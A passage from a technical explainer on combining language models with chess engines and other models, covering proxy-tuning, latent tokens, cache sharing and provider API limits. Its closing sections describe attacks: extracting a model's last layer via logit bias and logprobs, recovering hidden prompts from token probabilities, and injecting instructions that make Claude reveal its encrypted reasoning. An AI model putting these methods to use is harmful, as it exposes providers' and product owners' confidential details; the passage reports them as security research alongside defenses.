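Another of their methods restricts the draft to tokens that both models share and keeps the usual rule. Timor and colleagues tested both methods with Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and a tiny draft model with a different vocabulary. When summarizing news, Gemma wrote about 28 tokens per second alone and 37.5 with drafts checked as text. On the same task, the shared-token method reached 35.1 tokens per second in one setting but only 18.4 in another. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used software library, now uses the text method by default when vocabularies differ.

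### Short lists and slow connections

OpenAI's and Google's APIs report logprobs for some models, but Anthropic's doesn't. An API that reports them may include only the most likely tokens. Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning with GPT-3.5, whose API listed only the top five. The API also couldn't continue a partial reply, so they could adjust only the first token. They used multiple-choice questions about recent news, with A, B, C or D as the answer. Accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, a small but statistically significant gain. The test favored the method, because they had trained the small model on articles found by searching for the questions.

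A short list of the most likely tokens omits the tokens that proxy-tuning can change the most. In another experiment, the small model had learned to put four hash symbols before the final answer to a math problem. Proxy-tuned Llama 2 models did so in more than 99.7 percent of their answers, although the original models were extremely unlikely to. Software that received only the top five tokens would often lack the hash symbols' original probability, which it needs to multiply.

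Combining remote models token by token is also slow. If each request takes a tenth of a second and fetches one token, a 500-token answer takes at least 50 seconds. Each request must include the text so far. With a 1,000-token prompt, the requests would contain about 625,000 input tokens in total, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary call, though a provider may charge less for repeated text. Combining the models byte by byte would require several times as many requests.

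Drafting could reduce the number of requests. If a local model drafted five tokens at a time and 80 percent passed, the same answer would take about 136 requests. The API would have to accept the draft and return the large model's probabilities for it.

### What developers can do with text alone

When an API returns only text, a developer can have the large model write several candidates and use a small model to choose between them. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBOX-ADAPTER*, do this one sentence at a time. The large model writes several possible next sentences, and an "adapter" with 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters scores them. Software keeps the best few, and the large model continues from each. Sun and colleagues train the adapter to score correct solutions above the large model's own attempts. In effect, they are sampling from

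p(y) ∝ p_large(y) × e^g(y),

where *g* is the adapter's score for the answer *y*. This is the same form as the chess engine's reweighting, but the program never sees p_large. Likely answers simply turn up more often among the candidates.

The method improved results by up to 6.77 percent, and training it cost about a thirtieth as much as fine-tuning the large model through its provider. But the adapter can choose only from what the large model writes. If a good answer has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each attempt, ten attempts will include it less than 10 percent of the time. Proxy-tuning could raise the probability of that answer directly.

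In sketch-guided decoding, developed by Geng and colleagues, the large model instead writes an unconstrained draft, called the sketch. A small local model then rewrites it while software masks any token that would break the rules. They tested this on extracting facts from text, where every name had to come from a list of 1.5 million entities. Using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite GPT-4's drafts raised the F1 score from 45.2 to 52.4 on one dataset and from 43.6 to 46.1 on another.

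They also measured how much performance is lost without access to probabilities, using Llama 2 70B, whose probabilities they could read. On the first dataset, it scored 29.4 when it wrote freely, 43.6 when the small model rewrote its draft, and 55.8 when software applied the constraints to the large model directly. Rewriting gave a little more than half the improvement that direct constraints gave.

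A rewrite can also damage the content. When the task was to mark the grammatical structure of sentences, the small model fixed most of GPT-3.5's unbalanced brackets, but the share of outputs with missing words rose from 2.3 to 16.2 percent. In a chess lesson, a rewrite could replace an illegal move with a legal one and leave an explanation that no longer fits the move.

A developer who needs the probabilities themselves can estimate them by asking for the same next token many times. If a token appears in a share p̂ of *n* independent samples, the standard error of that estimate is about

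√(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

Estimating a token's probability from 1,000 samples gives a standard error of about 0.014 if the true probability is 0.3, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If the true probability is 0.01, the error is about 0.003, nearly a third of the value itself, and reducing it to a tenth of the value takes about 9,900 samples. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, in which case its estimated probability is zero and stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

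*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) found that estimating token probabilities from 1,000 samples worked nearly as well as using exact probabilities in most of the settings it tested. But its task was to judge whether a given model had written a text, and that judgment averages over many tokens, so individual errors matter less. When a model is generating text, one bad estimate can change a word and everything after it. A 500-token reply with 1,000 samples at each position would also require half a million samples. Sampling is more practical for a single decision, such as estimating how often a language model would choose each legal move in one chess position.

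## Passing internal states between models

A neural-network chess engine turns the board into vectors, transforms them layer by layer, and derives a move and an evaluation from the final vectors. A developer who can access the internals of both the engine and a language model can pass some of those vectors to the language model without putting them into words.

### Ways into a language model

A language model looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and its layers then work only on vectors. A developer can therefore put vectors from another network, called latent tokens, where embeddings would normally go, and the model processes them along with the words around them.

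The engine's vectors usually have the wrong length, and the language model has never learned to use them, so a small trained network, the projection, has to convert them. If h(s) is the engine's internal state for position *s*, the projection *H* produces *k* latent tokens, each as long as an embedding:

(z₁, …, zₖ) = H(h(s)).

Cross-attention adds new layers inside the language model instead of new entries in its input. In ordinary attention, the model computes a query from the current token's vector and compares it with a key for each token in the context so far. It then adds up those tokens' values, giving more weight to the ones whose keys match the query. In a cross-attention layer, the query still comes from the language model, but the keys and values come from the other network. For the current vector *x*, the layer computes

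x′ = x + g × softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V,

where *q* is the query, *K* and *V* hold the keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and *g* is a learned gate that controls how much the new information counts. If the chess network keeps one vector per square, the language model can look at different squares for each word it writes.

Either method requires reading the called model's activations and feeding vectors into the caller, which an ordinary text API doesn't allow. Training the connection also requires the caller's weights, even if training leaves them unchanged, because the training software has to trace the error in the caller's output back through every layer to the projection.

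### LLAMIA and its text-only twin

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares latent tokens with text. The paper's system, LLAMIA, connects the open-weight language model Qwen3 to Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source neural-network chess engine. LLAMIA takes 1,024 numbers from the 14th of the engine's 15 layers and projects them into 32 latent tokens.

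The language model controls when it calls the engine. After each tool call, the harness returns a short text summary and the latent tokens. The model can also try a move on the board and get new latent tokens for the resulting position.

Training has two stages, and the engine stays frozen in both, which means that its parameters don't change. In the first stage the language model is frozen too. The projection learns from about five million positions to produce latent tokens from which the language model can name the engine's move. The loss is

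L = −log p(engine's move | z₁, …, z₃₂, question).

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the projection and the language model together on the final tasks, such as writing commentary or predicting how hard people find a puzzle.

The control system, LLAMIA-Verb, uses the same language model, engine, tasks and reinforcement learning, but it gets only the text, about 150 tokens per call. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter versions with each other and with GPT-5.1, which used the engine as a text tool without special training.

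| Task | Measure | LLAMIA | LLAMIA-Verb | GPT-5.1 with engine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzle interest | Rank correlation | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Puzzle difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Commentary on a game | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Explaining a move | Overlap with human comments | 45.8 | 33.2 | 37.5 |
| Imitating human moves | Share predicted | 53% | 45% | 45% |
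| Solving puzzles | Share solved | 91.5% | 88.5% | Not reported |

A rank correlation of 1 means the system put the puzzles in the same order as people did, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The interest ratings come from votes by Lichess users, and the difficulty ratings from how often people solved each puzzle. For imitation, the system had to predict the move that a player of a given rating made, which is often not the best one. Networks built specially for this task predict 52 to 55 percent of moves correctly.

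The paper reports some results inconsistently. The puzzle difficulty result is 0.71 in most tables but 0.67 in one, and the score for explaining moves appears as both 45.8 and 50.3. The advantage over text is large either way.

The commentary scores call for more caution because GPT-4o awarded them and supplied the training reward, so both systems had been trained to write comments that GPT-4o scores highly. But Harini and colleagues also showed 12 experienced players comments on 15 positions. The players preferred LLAMIA's comments in 72 percent of 180 comparisons and, on a five-point scale, rated them 1.1 points higher for accuracy and 1.7 points higher for insight.

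### Checking where the gain comes from

The 32 latent tokens could help just by giving the language model more room to compute. To test this, Harini and colleagues filled the same slots with vectors from ChessCLIP, a network that encodes the board but isn't a chess engine. The score for interest fell to 0.08, difficulty to 0.24 and commentary to 0.29. A language model trained without any engine scored 0.07, 0.22 and 0.13 on the same three measures. Extra slots and extra chess training therefore explain little of the gain.

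They also retrained LLAMIA with some of its 32 latent tokens swapped for tokens from unrelated examples. The correlation for interest fell from 0.52 to 0.46 with four tokens swapped, and to 0.38 with eight. They call this a collapse toward the text-only system, but 0.38 is much closer to 0.52 than to the text-only system's 0.08. They didn't test swapping more than eight tokens.

Removing the text and keeping the latent tokens left the interest score at 0.52 and lowered the commentary score only from 0.75 to 0.73, though the model occasionally made errors about the board position. Even four latent tokens alongside the text gave a commentary score of 0.58. Increasing the number of latent tokens from 32 to 64 brought no further improvement. Weaker versions of the engine gave worse results, as expected if LLAMIA relies on the engine's knowledge.

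As a control, a small network trained directly on the engine's 1,024 numbers had a correlation of −0.07 for interest, no better than guessing, and predicted only 14 percent of human moves. Harini and colleagues conclude that these judgments can't be read directly from the engine's state. But the small network was probably bad at reading the state, because Stockfish's best move matches the human move 39 percent of the time, and a network with good access to a strong engine's preferences should have done much better than 14 percent. The control therefore leaves open which part of the state LLAMIA uses to predict interest.

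### A different way of using the engine

LLAMIA learned to consult the engine 1.9 times per task, compared with 2.9 for the text-only system. Each call used 32 more tokens, but LLAMIA used fewer tokens per task overall, 346 compared with 435. Its average response time was 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.2 for the text-only system.

LLAMIA also used the engine differently for different tasks. GPT-4o sorted 500 attempts per task by strategy. When playing to win, LLAMIA mostly followed the engine's top choice. When imitating people, its most common strategy was to consult the engine and then play something else. For commentary, it often tried an alternative move, consulted the engine about the result, and compared the two positions. The text-only system followed the engine's top choice in 62 to 76 percent of attempts on every task, even when imitating a weak player.

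The 12 players saw ten-move excerpts from games and correctly identified the text-only system as the AI 72 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for LLAMIA. A typical complaint about the text-only system was that it "never played a dubious move."

The interface allowed the text-only system to explore alternatives, since it had the same tools for making and undoing moves. Harini and colleagues suggest that exploring never helped in training because the text contained too little information to make the comparison useful.

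The same method worked in Go. With the engine KataGo and only 8,000 training positions, the 14-billion-parameter version correctly predicted 48 percent of moves by intermediate players and 50 percent of moves by strong amateurs, compared with 36 and 39 percent for the text-only version. The Go test covered only imitating human players, one of the tasks where the text-only approach had done comparatively well in chess.

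### Is text the bottleneck?

Harini and colleagues call text "a structural bottleneck", meaning that larger language models and more training won't remove the loss. They found that the gap persisted as the language model grew from 4 to 14 billion parameters and widened during training. The smallest LLAMIA scored 0.38 on puzzle interest, compared with 0.08 for the largest text-only system.

However, in Cui, Ling and Ng's study of strategy trees, text from an engine closed 90 percent of the gap between o3 and the engine on chess puzzles. The two results are compatible because they cover different tasks. LLAMIA scored 91.5 percent on puzzles with latent tokens and 88.5 percent without them, which also suggests that finding good moves needs little more than text. The big differences between LLAMIA's results with and without latent tokens are in judging what people find interesting or difficult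 and in explaining a game, and nobody has tried a full text tree on those tasks.

The main part of the paper describes the text given to LLAMIA-Verb as a short list of top moves, with a probability and a value for each. One appendix adds expected lines of play, and another lists figures for every move. If the short list is correct, the test shows only that a summary leaves out information. According to Harini and colleagues, puzzle interest depends on the engine's probabilities and values across many candidate moves, but software can print those numbers as text. At about 15 tokens per move, a typical position with 35 legal moves would take roughly 500 tokens. If the text already contained all those figures, something else must explain the low score on interest.

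The amount of information alone doesn't rule out text either. The engine's state is 1,024 numbers, which take up 16,384 bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so 150 tokens carry at most about 2,600 bits. At that rate, about 950 tokens could hold the whole state. Ordinary English carries far less than this maximum per token, but most of the engine's state is probably irrelevant to any one question.

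The latent channel also benefited more from training. Its projection was trained on millions of positions and then adjusted for the tasks with reinforcement learning, while the text kept a fixed format. LLAMIA-Verb might have done better with a text generator trained to choose which facts to include.

The 12 players estimated who was winning after reading each system's commentary. In complex positions, their estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with Stockfish's evaluation after they read LLAMIA's commentary and 0.28 after they read that of LLAMIA-Verb, the text-only system. In simple positions there was hardly any difference. LLAMIA's commentary is also text, so a model with access to the engine's state can evidently put much of what matters into words. LLAMIA-Verb lost information at least partly because it relied on a summary written without regard to the question.

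An experiment could settle much of this by training the same language model with several kinds of input from the engine:

- the short list of moves;
- the probability and value of every legal move, in text;
- a full tree of replies, in text;
- text from a writer trained on the same rewards;
- latent tokens made only from the moves' probabilities and values;
- latent tokens made from the full internal state.

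If fuller text brought the score for puzzle interest close to 0.52, the problem would be the short summary. If the probabilities and values worked as latent tokens but not as text, the information could be put into words, but the model would have trouble using it in that form. The evidence for a structural bottleneck would be strongest if only the full internal state worked.

### QUEEN

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, the hybrid that reached a rating of 2697, by connecting a newer Lc0 network to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, through 16 cross-attention layers. These layers draw on every stage of the chess network's computation, with one vector for each of the 64 squares. Their gates start at zero, so at first they don't change the language model's behavior.

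In the first phase of training, the engine and the language model are both frozen, and the new layers learn to answer questions whose answers software can check. The first questions are about where the pieces are and what they can do, and later ones are about the same things after a sequence of up to eight moves. QUEEN needs this last skill because it encodes the position only once, so it has to work out later positions itself when it analyzes a line of play, whereas LLAMIA can request new latent tokens. By the end of this phase, QUEEN answered 96 percent of the hardest questions correctly.

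GPT-5.6 Sol then supplied about 8,400 sample explanations, and training began to change the language model as well. This produced a version rated 1782. Seven rounds of distillation followed, in which the model learned to produce in one pass what had previously taken several:

1. The model suggests three moves in a position and analyzes the position after each.
2. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, including why the rejected moves are worse.
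3. Software compares the new line of play with the model's original one and discards the explanation if Stockfish doesn't rate the new line higher.
4. The model trains on the remaining explanations, usually about 250,000 per round.

The rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. With 32 games per rating, the drop in the fifth round could be chance, but the overall rise is far too large to be. Lc0's internal states don't account for all of the rise, because Stockfish also corrected the model's suggestions when all three were mistakes.

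QUEEN's first move was a mistake in only 3 percent of positions from human games, compared with 13 percent for Sol. But when Sol graded explanations for their use of chess concepts, it gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. Errors about concepts can remain after distillation because Stockfish checks only the moves, not the explanations.

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version that received the board as a text list of pieces instead of the chess network's states. After the training phase with Sol's examples, its first move avoided a mistake on 9.7 percent of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9 percent for the full system. The text contained none of the engine's analysis, so the comparison shows how much the language model depended on the engine's knowledge, but not whether that knowledge had to be passed as vectors.

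QUEEN still plays worse than the chess network inside it, even though that network passes vectors, not text, to the language model. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting the chess network's knowledge into language.

The choice between cross-attention and latent tokens seems less important. On the hardest training questions, SmolLM3 scored 96.1 percent with cross-attention and 93.2 percent with 64 latent tokens, which needed less than a fifth as many new parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues could not compare QUEEN directly with LLAMIA because LLAMIA's models were not available when they did their tests.

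### When both models are language models

Two language models can already exchange text, so passing internal states between them needs a stronger justification. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) gives two common reasons. Text reduces a rich internal state to a string of tokens, and many of its words are there more for fluency than for the task. Text is also slow to produce because the sender has to generate it one token at a time.

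In 2024, researchers at Google presented an early version called CALM. They trained cross-attention layers between two frozen language models so that a large general model could use what a smaller model had learned, for example about rarely written languages.

Later systems mostly pass the key-value cache. As a language model processes text, it stores the keys and values for every token at every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A developer can pass one model's cache to another model, which can then attend to it as if it had processed the text itself.

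Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, did this with models from different families, whose caches aren't compatible. They trained a network called a fuser to combine the sender's cache with the receiver's:

C′ₙ = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ).

Here Cₙ is the receiver's cache at layer *n*, Sₙ the sender's cache at a matching layer, and Fₙ the fuser for that layer. Both language models stay frozen, but each pair needs its own fuser. For a receiver with 596 million parameters, the fuser had 478 million.

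Across three senders, fusing caches beat text messages by an average of 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points. It was also faster. In one test, an answer took 0.45 seconds with fused caches and 1.6 seconds with text. Most of the difference was the time the sender took to write about 80 tokens.

The paper's controls suggest that little of the improvement came from the second model's knowledge. The table averages Qwen3-0.6B's scores on four multiple-choice tests.

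| Setup | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
| Receiver after fine-tuning | 41.5 |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6 |
| Cache fused with that of an identical copy | 46.4 |
| Cache fused with that of Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0 |

Fusing a model with an identical copy of itself, which has no knowledge to add, gave about 86 percent of the total improvement and beat text from a different model. Most of the advantage over text therefore came from the trained fuser. The models were also very small by 2026 standards.

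### Copies of the same model

If all the agents are copies of one model, their caches are already compatible, so no training is needed. LatentMAS, described in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), relies on this compatibility. Its agents have roles such as planner, critic and solver. An agent reasons by feeding its final-layer vector back in as its next input, up to 80 times, then passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text.

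The vectors that leave the last layer differ from those that normally enter the first, so software converts them with a fixed matrix,

W ≈ W_out⁺ W_in,

where W_in holds the model's input embeddings, W_out its output embeddings, and ⁺ marks an approximate inverse. Software can compute this from the model's weights in one step.

LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the same agents exchanging text and produced 71 to 84 percent fewer tokens. Its accuracy gains over text were small, averaging 2.8 percent when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6 percent when a final agent combined the work of several specialists. Some results were slightly worse than with text. On two math competitions with 30 problems each, every gain was a single problem.

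Zou and colleagues calculate that reasoning in vectors could be up to 471 times as efficient as reasoning in text for Qwen3-14B. This figure is a theoretical limit on how much information the vectors can express, and doesn't measure how much of that information the next agent uses.

### Swapping the message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested what the receiver uses by giving it the cache from a different question. If the content of the message matters, accuracy should drop:

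effect = accuracy with the right cache − accuracy with another question's cache.

The first test used questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone. The sender read four made-up facts, each linking one nonsense word to another, and the receiver had to pick the right link from four options. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B was correct every time. With a cache of irrelevant facts, it was right about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing. When it got another question's cache, about 64 percent of its answers matched that question's correct option, so the receiver was clearly using the cache.

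On ordinary tests of math, science and medicine, the effect nearly disappeared. For the Qwen3 models, using another question's cache instead of the right one changed scores by no more than 2.8 points, the average gain that LatentMAS had reported for agents in sequence. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache on those questions but hardly needed the sender's reasoning, presumably because it could work out the answer itself.

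Cheng and colleagues also tested other systems with their made-up facts. KVComm, which passes the cache from only some layers, transferred part of the information. They detected no transfer of the facts with the released fuser from Cache-to-Cache, which fits the result with the identical copy. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), another test of this kind, likewise concludes that overall scores don't reveal how such systems work.

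LLAMIA should be closer to the case with made-up facts, because a language model can't reproduce a strong chess engine's computation on its own. Replacing all 32 latent tokens in the trained system with those from another position would test this more directly than retraining the system with a few wrong tokens.

Newer methods have raised scores further. *J-Comm* (2026) compares four ways for two copies of Qwen3-8B to exchange information. One, CIPHER, sends an average of the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This average carries the model's uncertainty but not its full internal state.

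| Method | MATH500 (math) | GPQA (science) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-Comm | 95.2% | 49.5% |
| StateBridge | 93.2% | 52.5% |
| LatentMAS | 86.8% | 47.1% |
| CIPHER | 84.2% | 41.4% |

StateBridge ranked first on science and second on math. It has the sender write a plan in text, then extracts the corresponding internal states. The table compares these methods only with each other, not with an ordinary text message, so it can't show whether the extra access was worth having.

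### An open model as interpreter

Outsiders can't connect a closed language model in this way, so Harini and colleagues propose a compromise in which LLAMIA reads the engine's state and replies in text to the closed model's questions. For example, the closed model might send a question about why a quiet move was better than an obvious capture. LLAMIA would try both moves, compare the engine's states and write an explanation. The closed model would be making an ordinary tool call, and only the exchange between LLAMIA and the engine would be unreadable to people.

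The paper reports no test of this arrangement. The best evidence in its favor is that people judged complex positions much better after reading LLAMIA's comments. A closed model might benefit in the same way, but it would rely on a 14-billion-parameter model to choose what to mention and to describe it correctly. It couldn't check the latent tokens, though it could ask follow-up questions or consult the engine separately.

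Game commentary would be a good test. GPT-5.1 could write it with LLAMIA as its tool, and judges could compare the result with commentary by GPT-5.1 using the engine directly (0.55 in the earlier test) and by LLAMIA alone (0.75). Predicting puzzle interest would be a poor test, because LLAMIA could output its own prediction and GPT-5.1 could copy it.

The interpreter still needs access to the specialist's activations. Lc0 is open, so anyone can build an interpreter for chess. If a specialist's owner keeps its weights private, only the owner, or someone the owner trusts with the activations, could build the interpreter and offer its answers through an API.

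## What model providers expose and why they withhold the rest

Most ways of combining models need access to more than text. The companies that run the strongest language models decide who gets that access, and they offer less of it now than they did in 2023.

### Access in late 2026

The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs with an open-weight model that a developer runs on their own hardware. The last column gives the kind of combination each feature makes possible.

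| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Open-weight model | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured calls | Yes | Yes, but developers can't force the newest models to make one | Yes | Using an engine or another model as a tool |
| Logprobs | Up to 20 per token, only with reasoning off | None | The whole vocabulary | Combining two models' probabilities |
| Logit bias | Older models | None | Yes | Favoring moves that an engine rates highly |
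| Prefilled answers | No | Not since Claude 4.6 | Yes | Two models taking turns within one reply |
| Visible reasoning | Encrypted | Summary only | Complete | Having one model check another's working |
| Fine-tuning | Existing customers, until January 2027 | One 2024 model, through Amazon | Yes | Training a caller for a particular specialist |
| Internal states | No | No | Yes | Latent tokens, cross-attention, shared caches |

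OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from any request that doesn't set the reasoning effort to `none`. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't either. A developer therefore can't get both OpenAI's best answers and any token probabilities from the same request.

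Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to calling Claude with OpenAI's software, lists logprobs and logit bias among the settings that Claude's API ignores. Google's API reports logprobs for some models.

Most of the access listed in the open-weight column comes from having the weights. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software should return the complete reasoning of the company's open-weight models, and notes that its hosted models don't offer this. Developers don't need to own the hardware to get this kind of access. In an example in HKU SPACE's *Unlock model insights with log probability support for Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's cloud service returns logprobs for a Llama model that the customer has uploaded.

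### What providers have withdrawn

Until 2023, OpenAI's API let developers submit a passage and get the log probability of every token in it. Speculative decoding between two companies' models would need that feature.

Next, OpenAI stopped offering logprobs for its reasoning models. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the change to o1-preview, released in 2024. Microsoft, which sells the same models through its cloud, also lists logit bias as unsupported on them.

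Logprobs would be less informative for a reasoning model anyway. The model writes its reasoning *r* before its answer *a*, so the true probability of an answer is a sum over everything it might have thought first:

p(a) = Σ p(r) × p(a | r).

Suppose a model's reasoning favors a bishop move in 60 percent of attempts and a knight move in the other 40 percent. In each attempt, the reasoning settles on a move before the model writes its answer, so the logprob of that move would be close to 0, or near certainty. Only repeated attempts would reveal the 60–40 split. With Claude Opus 5.5, a hundred attempts with 2,000 tokens of reasoning each would cost about $4 and measure the split to within about five percentage points.

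Anthropic has also withdrawn prefilling, which let a developer write the start of Claude's answer and have Claude continue from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once advertised this as a "unique ability", but according to *Thinking*, the API has rejected prefilled answers since Claude 4.6. With prefilling, a harness could stop Claude in midsentence, insert a chess engine's result and let Claude continue. The harness now has to deliver the result through a normal tool call or a new message. Prefilling also let software choose at random between two models with the same vocabulary for each token of a reply, thereby sampling from the average of their probabilities without seeing any of them.

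The newest Claude models also don't support forced tool calls. A developer can tell the model when to consult the chess engine Stockfish, but can't force it to. A developer who wants every answer checked has to run the engine separately and put its analysis into the model's context.

Starting with the API version of October 21, 2026, Anthropic rejects any request that sets the temperature or similar sampling options. Its newest models default to a top-p of 0.99, so they sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up 99 percent of the probability. Someone who estimates probabilities by counting samples will never see the tokens in the last 1 percent, however many samples they draw.

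Developers can now see less of Claude's reasoning than they once could. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full. With Claude 4, Anthropic replaced the full text with a summary written by a different model, and developers who needed the original had to contact the sales team. No API setting now returns the original text, and the newest models omit even the summary unless a developer requests it.

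OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and in July it cut off those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Claude has never been widely available for fine-tuning. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced a service for the small model Claude 3 Haiku, which was at the time the only managed service for fine-tuning any Claude model. AWS still lists Claude 3 Haiku among the models customers can fine-tune.

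### How scores reveal part of a model

One reason to withhold token scores is that they contain information about the model's parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used OpenAI's ordinary API to recover the last layer of two of its models for less than $20.

That layer multiplies the model's final internal state by a matrix to get one score for each token:

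z = Wh.

The state *h* has *d* numbers, and *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the state. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the state in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 8,192 numbers. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *d* columns of *W*, so all the lists lie in a space with only *d* dimensions.

A toy model might have three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, with the third token's score always the sum of the other two. Three prompts might produce the scores (2, 1, 3), (0, 3, 3) and (1, −1, 0). The third list is half the first minus half the second, so it adds no new direction, and no later list will either. Someone who collects enough lists can conclude that the hidden size is two.

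Carlini and colleagues did the same with real models. They sent more than *d* random prompts, put the resulting lists of scores into a matrix *Q*, and used singular value decomposition, a standard method, to measure how much the lists varied in each independent direction. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, whose hidden size is 2,048, the variation dropped sharply after about 2,048 directions, leaving only rounding error.

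The same calculation recovers the layer itself, apart from one ambiguity. It gives

W̃ = WG,

where *G* is an unknown *d* × *d* matrix. The scores can't reveal *G*, because a model with the matrix *WG* and the states *G*⁻¹*h* would produce exactly the same scores.

OpenAI's API didn't return complete lists of scores. It gave the five highest logprobs and also accepted a logit bias, a number from −100 to 100 that a developer could add to a token's score. Together, these were enough. Add a large bias *B* to an unlikely token *i* so that it enters the top five alongside the usual favorite, R. If the API then reports the logprobs *y*, the difference between the two original scores is

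zᵢ − zᴿ = yᵢ − yᴿ − B.

Suppose the API returns log probabilities of −0.1 for the unlikely token, with a bias of 10 applied to it, and −2.4 for R. Without the bias, the difference is −0.1 + 2.4 − 10 = −7.7, so the token was about 1/2,200 as likely as R. Each request can test four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
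| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the attack, and it confirmed that all five sizes were right. At its request, Carlini and colleagues didn't publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models, and they didn't extract the last layers of the three models for which they had estimated the cost of doing so.

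Recovering a model's last layer is far from stealing the whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because those aren't linear, and they knew of no immediate practical use for the last layer alone. The hidden size is more commercially sensitive, since it often correlates with the total number of parameters, which companies keep secret.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defenses, and each has a cost:

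- Removing logit bias stops the attack, but also stops developers from using it to constrain a model's output or imitate fine-tuning.
- A list of banned tokens keeps part of that function and still blocks the attack.
- Refusing requests that use both logit bias and logprobs makes the attack about ten times as expensive.
- Adding noise to the scores can prevent the attack but makes the scores less useful.

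Hiding logprobs doesn't conceal a token's score if developers can still set a bias on that token. They can raise the bias until the token becomes the model's top choice, and the bias needed reveals the score. The best version of this attack took 3.7 requests per token, compared with a quarter of a request when the API returned the top five logprobs.

But all of the attacks needed logit bias. The results justify restricting that feature, especially in combination with logprobs, but they don't show that a short list of logprobs is dangerous by itself. A provider could still report the top few logprobs, which developers could use to estimate a model's confidence.

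### Recovering a hidden prompt

Token probabilities also contain information about the text that came before them. If a company builds a product on a language model and gives the model secret instructions, a customer who could read its probabilities might be able to work out those instructions.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first checked how long next-token probabilities retain information about earlier text. They replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and compared the probabilities at later points in the two versions. Small differences remained even far from the changed word, mostly among tokens with very low probabilities.

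They then trained a small language model to reconstruct prompts from all 32,000 of Llama 2 7B's next-token probabilities, using about 2.3 million prompts of at most 64 tokens. It exactly recovered 27 percent of similar prompts it hadn't seen, and 23 percent when the probabilities came from the chat version of Llama 2. Asking the chat version to reveal its instructions, in 20 different ways, never produced an exact copy.

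The method did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, recovering exactly 6 to 11 percent of programming requests and of conversations from an Anthropic dataset. Asking the original version of Llama 2 for its prompt often worked better if the attacker knew the best wording, since that model had no training to keep secrets.

The secret instructions of a commercial product can be far longer than 64 tokens, so these rates probably don't apply to them. A short list of logprobs also leaves out the unlikely tokens, which hold much of the information. But an attacker who can set logit bias can recover the full list with the kind of search Carlini and colleagues used. At 16 steps per token, a vocabulary of 32,000 would take about half a million requests. That is expensive for a chess tutor's instructions but might be worthwhile for a valuable product.

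### Distillation

Through distillation, a rival can copy a model's abilities without access to its parameters, by training another model on the original's answers. The original's reasoning is especially valuable for distillation because it shows how the model reached an answer.

In 2026 Anthropic accused unnamed groups of doing this "on an industrial scale", with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes one of their methods. When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted thinking block. The developer sends the block back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that Claude can continue where it left off. If the developer has changed the earlier conversation, Claude may follow instructions in the new text and print its decrypted reasoning.

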